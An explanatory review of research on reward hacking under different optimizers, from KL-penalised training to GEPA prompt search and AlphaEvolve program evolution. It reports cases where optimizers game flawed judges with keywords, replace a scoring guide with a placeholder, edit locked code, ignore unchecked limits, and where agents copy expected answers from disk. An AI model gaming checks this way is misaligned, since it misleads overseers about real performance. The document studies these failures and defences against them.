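where p(y) is its probability under the original model and λ is larger when the penalty is weaker. The formula doesn't depend on how anyone finds the solution. If ES and a policy gradient both solved this problem perfectly, they would produce the same answers and exploit the same errors. Best-of-Poisson comes very close to this solution when the scores are evenly distributed, with an excess KL divergence of at most 0.007 for the same average score. In practice, optimizers differ because they solve the problem imperfectly, or because they have no KL penalty and stop at different points.

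The amount of data behind a reward model also limits what any optimizer can gain. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, find that the improvement in true reward is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the allowed KL divergence. Once K is well above log M, moving further from the original model can't be expected to help. More data raises the limit only slowly. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, so it raises the possible improvement by about 41%.

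In Aouad and colleagues' simplified mathematical model, this limit applies however the answers are chosen. They then tested the relationship with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it fitted well both for best-of-n and for reweighting answers by their scores. These tests are evidence that data and KL divergence matter, but they did not include ES.

### Why the true reward turns down

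Random errors alone don't always make the true reward fall. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. An answer that scores 4 points above average on the proxy is then 2 points better on average. The other 2 points are noise, but answers with higher proxy scores are still better on average. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For instance, longer answers may be better within the training data, but a reward model may keep giving them higher scores long after extra length has stopped helping.

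Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this geometrically for problems with a finite number of states and actions. The paper describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with less weight on later steps. The expected reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so it increases steadily in one direction. The possible frequencies form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners.

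A two-dimensional example shows how the true reward can rise and then fall. Suppose a policy has two parameters, x and y, which both start at 0. The proxy is x + y, the true reward is y − x/2, and the limits are y ≤ 1 and x ≤ 4.

1. The steepest way to increase the proxy is to raise x and y equally. At x = 1 and y = 1, the proxy is 2 and the true reward has risen to 0.5.
2. Now y has reached its limit, so the only way to increase the proxy is to raise x.
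3. At x = 4 and y = 1, the proxy is 5 but the true reward has fallen to −1.

The proxy and true reward directions are about 72 degrees apart, so moving in the proxy direction raises both rewards at first. At the boundary, the only remaining way to raise the proxy lowers the true reward.

In experiments on small grid worlds, decision trees and randomly generated problems, Karwowski and colleagues found that the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. This percentage depends on how they generated the proxies, so it isn't an estimate for real tasks. They gradually increased the optimization pressure in two ways but used the same planning algorithm for both, so they did not compare different kinds of optimizer. They expect most optimizers to follow roughly the steepest path, but that might not hold for ES with wide noise.

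An optimizer that fully maximizes the proxy in this example ends at x = 4 and y = 1 whatever path it takes. ES could avoid that corner if its noise kept the average policy away from it, but this would have the same effect as stopping early.

### The cost of stopping safely

The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop. If the true reward's direction is known to be within an angle θ of the proxy's, the program measures how much the proxy increases per unit of distance the policy moves, and stops when this rate falls below sin θ times the steepest possible rate.

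In the example, the rate is at its maximum on the first stretch and drops to 71% of that at the boundary. This is below the threshold of 95% (the sine of 72 degrees is 0.95), so the rule stops the optimizer at x = 1 and y = 1, just before the true reward falls. If θ were 30 degrees, the threshold would be 50% and the optimizer could safely continue.

The rule is cautious because it has to protect against every true reward within the angle. Suppose the true reward were instead x − y/2, which is also 72 degrees from the proxy. The rule would stop at the same point, with a true reward of 0.5, even though continuing to x = 4 would have raised it to 3.5.

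In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the rule prevented the decline every time, but on average it lost 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment's size and type. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. The guarantee holds only if θ is large enough. If the true reward is further from the proxy than assumed, the policy may do as badly as one trained without the rule. Both θ and the distance moved would be hard to estimate for a large language model.

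### Scoring errors that do no harm

Whether an error causes trouble also depends on how the optimizer responds to it. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) classifies a proxy's errors by their effect on policy gradients.

| Scoring error | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| A bad answer gets a higher score than the best answer | Harmful: training may favour the bad answer |
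| A common bad answer gets a middling score | Harmful: training may get stuck on it for a long time |
| A wrong score is still below the current average | Usually harmless, unless the answer is the best one |
| A very rare answer gets the wrong score | Harmless for a limited amount of training |
| A common, mediocre answer gets too low a score | Can help: training moves on to better answers sooner |

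The last effect is surprising, but it follows from how policy gradients work. In the simplest case, the logit of an answer, the number from which the model calculates its probability, changes at a rate of

(probability of the answer) × (its reward − the average reward).

Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.1%, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and all other answers have a reward of −1. The average reward is about −0.64, so the logits of both the best and the mediocre answer rise, but the mediocre answer's rises about 175 times as fast because it is more common. If the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre answer a reward of −1, only the best answer's logit rises. Shang and colleagues prove that training can take arbitrarily longer with the correct rewards than with this error if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

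The proof assumes a simple model, a single prompt and exact gradients, but a test on a language model gave consistent results. The test used GRPO to train a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half a point for each could lead the model to learn only the easier one, while rewarding it only for following both could lead it to learn both. Partial credit worked better in other cases, so this isn't a general argument against it.

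The classification also helps explain why a reward model's accuracy poorly predicts how well it works in training. Shang and colleagues trained four language models, each with 13 different reward models. Ignoring errors that were probably harmless usually improved predictions of which reward model would work best. But the correlation between this adjusted accuracy and how much the language model improved stayed below 0.4, and was sometimes negative.

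The categories would change with a different optimizer. An overrated answer that the model gives 0.1% of the time may barely affect an early policy-gradient update that uses exact gradients. But if that answer has the highest score, best-of-n with 1,000 samples returns it 63% of the time. GRPO could amplify it after sampling it once, while ES with greedy decoding would be less likely to produce it at all.

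## Evolving prompts against an automatic judge

Prompt search, like best-of-n, can exploit a flawed scorer without changing the language model's parameters. It changes only the prompt, the text that tells the model how to do its task. A program repeatedly revises the prompt and keeps the versions that score well. This search is gradient-free, and the score often comes from a second language model acting as a judge.

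### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

A genetic algorithm mutates its candidates at random. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, instead have a language model read what went wrong and write the mutation. Their method, short for Genetic-Pareto, works as follows:

1. Pick a prompt from the pool and run it on a small batch of training problems.
2. Collect the model's reasoning, its answers, the scores and any text from the evaluator, such as a compiler's error messages.
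3. Give all this to a language model, which works out why the failures happened and writes a new prompt.
4. Run the new prompt on the same batch, and discard it unless its average score is higher.
5. Otherwise, add it to the pool and score it on every problem in a validation set.
6. When the budget runs out, return the prompt with the best average validation score.

GEPA expanded one prompt from a one-line request for a search query into a page of advice. For example, if the first search found the population of a small parish but the question was about the wider region, the model should search for the region next.

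The "Pareto" part decides which prompts get revised. GEPA considers only prompts that have the best score on at least one validation problem, and favours those that lead on more problems. Suppose the pool contains three prompts:

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| Prompt B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| Prompt C | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.60 |

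GEPA picks A two-thirds of the time, B one-third, and never C. It prefers B to C, despite C's higher average, because B can do something the others can't. This resembles quality-diversity search, with problems in place of cells. On four tasks, GEPA raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the best prompt and 5.1 for keeping the top four. As in the maze, escaping a local optimum depended on which candidates the search kept.

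### GEPA against GRPO

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on six tasks, using the model Qwen3 8B. GRPO had 24,000 rollouts per task, where a rollout is one attempt at a problem, including its scoring.

| Task | Before | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
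| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (using an outside model without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA scored higher than GRPO on five tasks, though by less than a point on LiveBench-Math, and GRPO scored higher on AIME. The paper's claim of "up to 35 times" fewer rollouts comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. Most of GEPA's rollouts went on validation, which only helps to choose between prompts.

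The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of avoiding backpropagation, because GEPA also received more information. GRPO learned from a numerical score for each attempt, while GEPA could use written feedback on why an attempt failed. GRPO also had few rollouts compared with recent projects, which Agrawal and colleagues say typically use up to hundreds of thousands. They trained GRPO with LoRA, which updates only small added matrices, but report a similar result when they trained all the parameters.

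### Where the advantage depends on the task

*Naive Prompt Optimization* (Chang and Chen, 2026) dropped the pool and repeatedly revised a single prompt. This matched or beat GEPA with fewer rollouts, and its lead grew when a stronger model wrote the revisions. According to Wahi, GRPO still did better on some of the paper's tasks.

GEPA can also make a prompt worse. When *Reflection in the Dark* (2026) started GEPA from a defective prompt for GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, accuracy fell from 23.8% to 13.5%. Another method, which tests several explanations for each failure and sometimes restarts at random, reached 87.6% from the same prompt.

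In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), a prompt produced by GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 85.2% to 90.8%. The prompt worked on problems outside the training set, but it came from one run, so another run might do better or worse.

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where a model works in a computer terminal, GEPA expanded the prompt from 5 lines to 195. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) found that the added text was a set of lessons named after individual tasks, apparently with details copied from them. GEPA had partly memorized its training problems, and the lessons it wrote after the first set of tasks hurt performance on the next set.

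### Copying a judge's vocabulary

Prompt search can also exploit the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running such searches in production, mostly to improve systems that review contracts and other legal documents.

One judge compared the system's explanation of each defect with a human reviewer's, but gave too much weight to certain keywords. The optimizer rewrote the prompt so that every explanation began with standard text full of those keywords, and the share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system's precision at finding defects, which was the true objective, did not change.

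Other failures came from the software and data around the judge. In an early prototype, the optimizer replaced a judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained any scores, so the software silently filled in a 3 out of 5 for everything. These default scores happened to be closer to the human scores than the judge's real ratings, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the optimizer selected the broken prompt. In another case, a data error had marked a contract without required tax clauses as acceptable, and the optimizer deleted the correct tax rules from the prompt to match the wrong label.

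This is one practitioner's account of a production system that outsiders can't rerun. All the models came from one family, and each pass rate comes from a single run. Wahi doesn't give the number of cases behind the jump from 23.1% to 80.0%. The suites that scored explanations separately had fewer than 20 cases each, and no case count below 20 could produce both percentages, so the two rates probably cover different numbers of cases. The account shows that such an exploit can happen, but not how often it does.

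In *PrefPO* (2026), a language model looked for instructions that seemed to game the evaluation, such as needless extra restrictions, in prompts optimized on a public benchmark. It flagged 86% of the prompts from the optimizer TextGrad and 37% of those from PrefPO, the paper's own method. It also flagged 12.8% of the original prompts, so some of these flags are probably false alarms.

### Weights, selection and prompts

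In the theoretical paper from the previous section, Wahi compares changing the prompt with training the weights and selecting among samples (best-of-n). Training can make very rare answers common, while best-of-n can return only answers that appear among its samples. A new prompt changes many answers at once through a shared instruction, but prompting can produce only behaviour that some prompt brings out of the fixed model.

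Wahi uses an example to show that the method that can move furthest isn't always the most exposed to the scorer's errors. There are three possible answers, all worthless and equally likely at first. The scorer wrongly gives the second answer 1 point and the others 0. One method can change the probabilities to 70%, 15% and 15%, a KL divergence of 0.280. Another can change them only to 33%, 40% and 27%, a KL divergence of 0.013. The first method can move about 20 times as far, but it can only make the overrated answer less likely, so it can't raise the average score. The second raises it from 0.33 to 0.40 without any real improvement.

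A second example has five answers and two flawed scorers, one that overrates rare bad answers and one that overrates a common bad answer. The table shows the true reward, which starts at 0.31. Simple formulas stand in for training and prompting, and the prompt formula has only one adjustable number.

| Method | Rare bad answers overrated | Common bad answer overrated |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Rises to 0.67, then falls to 0.40 | Falls to 0.09 |
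| Best-of-n | Rises to 0.68, then falls to 0.10 | Falls to 0 |
| Prompting | Ends at 0.60 | Falls to 0.04 |

The restricted prompt method does well with the first scorer because it can't concentrate on the rare answers. The restriction doesn't help with the second scorer, because the bad answer is already common.

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) compared the three approaches on language models. They rebuilt 32 real regulations as they stood before the authorities closed known loopholes. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote plans to score well under the rules, and another language model simulated the results. They did not tell the Qwen model to look for loopholes. Whenever a plan exploited one, a new rule banned it. All the methods had the same number of rollouts, but best-of-n used them in one pass without the new rules.

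| Method | Historical loopholes found | Plans that matched a historical loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 53.75% | 84.34% |
| Repeated prompting with the new rules | 42.81% | 79.32% |
| EvoPrompt, an evolutionary search | 53.44% | 78.73% |
| Reinforcement learning (a variant of GRPO) | 61.25% | 90.85% |

Reinforcement learning found the most, but evolution found almost nine-tenths as many. Counting only the first plan that each method discovered for each regulation, the two were nearly equal, at 44.37% and 43.44%. The lead of reinforcement learning came from continuing to find new loopholes after the first ones closed. (The paper also mentions a 25-fold gap in score, but that comes from a single example about social media.)

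These results count against the idea that gradient-free search is generally safer, but they don't support the claim that it hacks more. They don't cover ES or GEPA. A language model decided which plans matched a loophole, and it agreed with human annotators on 93 of 100 pairs.

### Readable text, unpredictable effects

A reviewer can read a prompt, compare it with the previous version and undo a change, none of which is practical with billions of altered weights. This is why the task-by-task lessons on Terminal-Bench were easy to spot.

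Reading a prompt doesn't reveal how a model will respond to it. Agrawal and colleagues showed this by running GEPA in reverse, to find harmless-looking text that lowers accuracy. The resulting prompt mixed the usual instructions with trivia, such as the fact that honey never spoils. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 76% to 10%. The model had misread the formatting instruction and ended most of its responses with the words "final answer" instead of a number.

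A limit on prompt length or the number of edits restricts how much the text changes, so it is not equivalent to a KL penalty, which limits how much the answers change. A single added line can change the answers a great deal.

### Loopholes in program search

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, evolves computer programs in a similar way. A language model proposes changes to the code, and an evaluator runs each program and scores it. In the usual setup for *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), each program is a search method, and its score is the quality of the best mathematical object it finds in a fixed time. The evaluator is ordinary code rather than a language model, so persuasive wording has no effect on it, but it can still have loopholes.

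*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes reward hacking as a frequent failure in AlphaEvolve experiments. It reports one user's example of a program that created a new type of list and changed the meaning of its "length". Random mutations would hardly ever produce a trick like this, but a language model that knows how to program can.

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) documents two exploits in OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve. The programs had to choose which parts of a text a language model should keep in its limited memory. The evaluator didn't check how many parts a program kept, and evolution produced a program that ignored the limit. The researchers added the check, corrected the programs and reran the tests. In a later run, evolution changed code that was supposed to be locked. OpenEvolve marks which code may change,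 but it didn't enforce the marking or mention it in its standard instructions to the language model that writes the programs. The researchers discarded that program and reported an earlier one.

According to *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), program search without a smooth score tends to either stall or exploit the evaluator.

### Defences and their gaps

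The most direct defence is to prevent the optimizer from tampering with the evaluator. In *RadonBench* (2026), a set of geometry problems, the optimizer can change only four functions, and a separate evaluator checks each program's proposed solutions and calculates the scores. *Evo-Bench* (2026) tests whether language models can improve the software around an AI agent. The models can read the expected answers to diagnose failures, but they can't change the scoring code, and the agent runs in a separate sandbox.

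Access to answers can greatly inflate scores. In Wahi's early tests, agents found saved results on disk and copied the expected answers, scoring 47 out of 47. Without file access, the same system scored 68.1%. The copying was discovered because the agents passed a faulty test case that required them to flag an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, which no honest review would do. Wahi now deliberately includes such impossible cases, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

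Held-out problems reveal memorization. *Prompt Optimization as a State-Space Search Problem* (2025) reports that accuracy on reasoning tasks rose from 40% to 80% on the problems used for the search, but only from 20% to 50% on the test set. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), programs from AlphaEvolve also improved less on test data than during the search.

Testing on held-out cases doesn't reveal a flaw in the judge, because a judge that rewards certain keywords will reward them there too. Detecting that exploit takes a different measure of quality, which in Wahi's example was precision at finding defects. A second judge can help, but two language models may wrongly reward the same phrases.

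Improving the judge is difficult. Wahi rewrote one judge's scoring guide four times without any gain. Asking for the reasons before the score raised exact agreement with the reference scores from 46.3% with the original guide to 51.9%, which is only three more matches out of 54. A language model had produced 39 of the 54 reference scores.

Asking a language model to review each change has similar limits. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes a critique agent that caught many common loopholes before the search began, but new ones still appeared. Wahi's system also has a reviewer, but simple mechanical checks can overrule its approval, and the system reverses any change that lowers the measured pass rate. Over about 50 rounds, the system blocked or reversed 13 changes, six of which the reviewer had approved. One of those six cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Reversing changes that lower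 the score wouldn't have stopped the keyword exploit, because the exploit raised the score.
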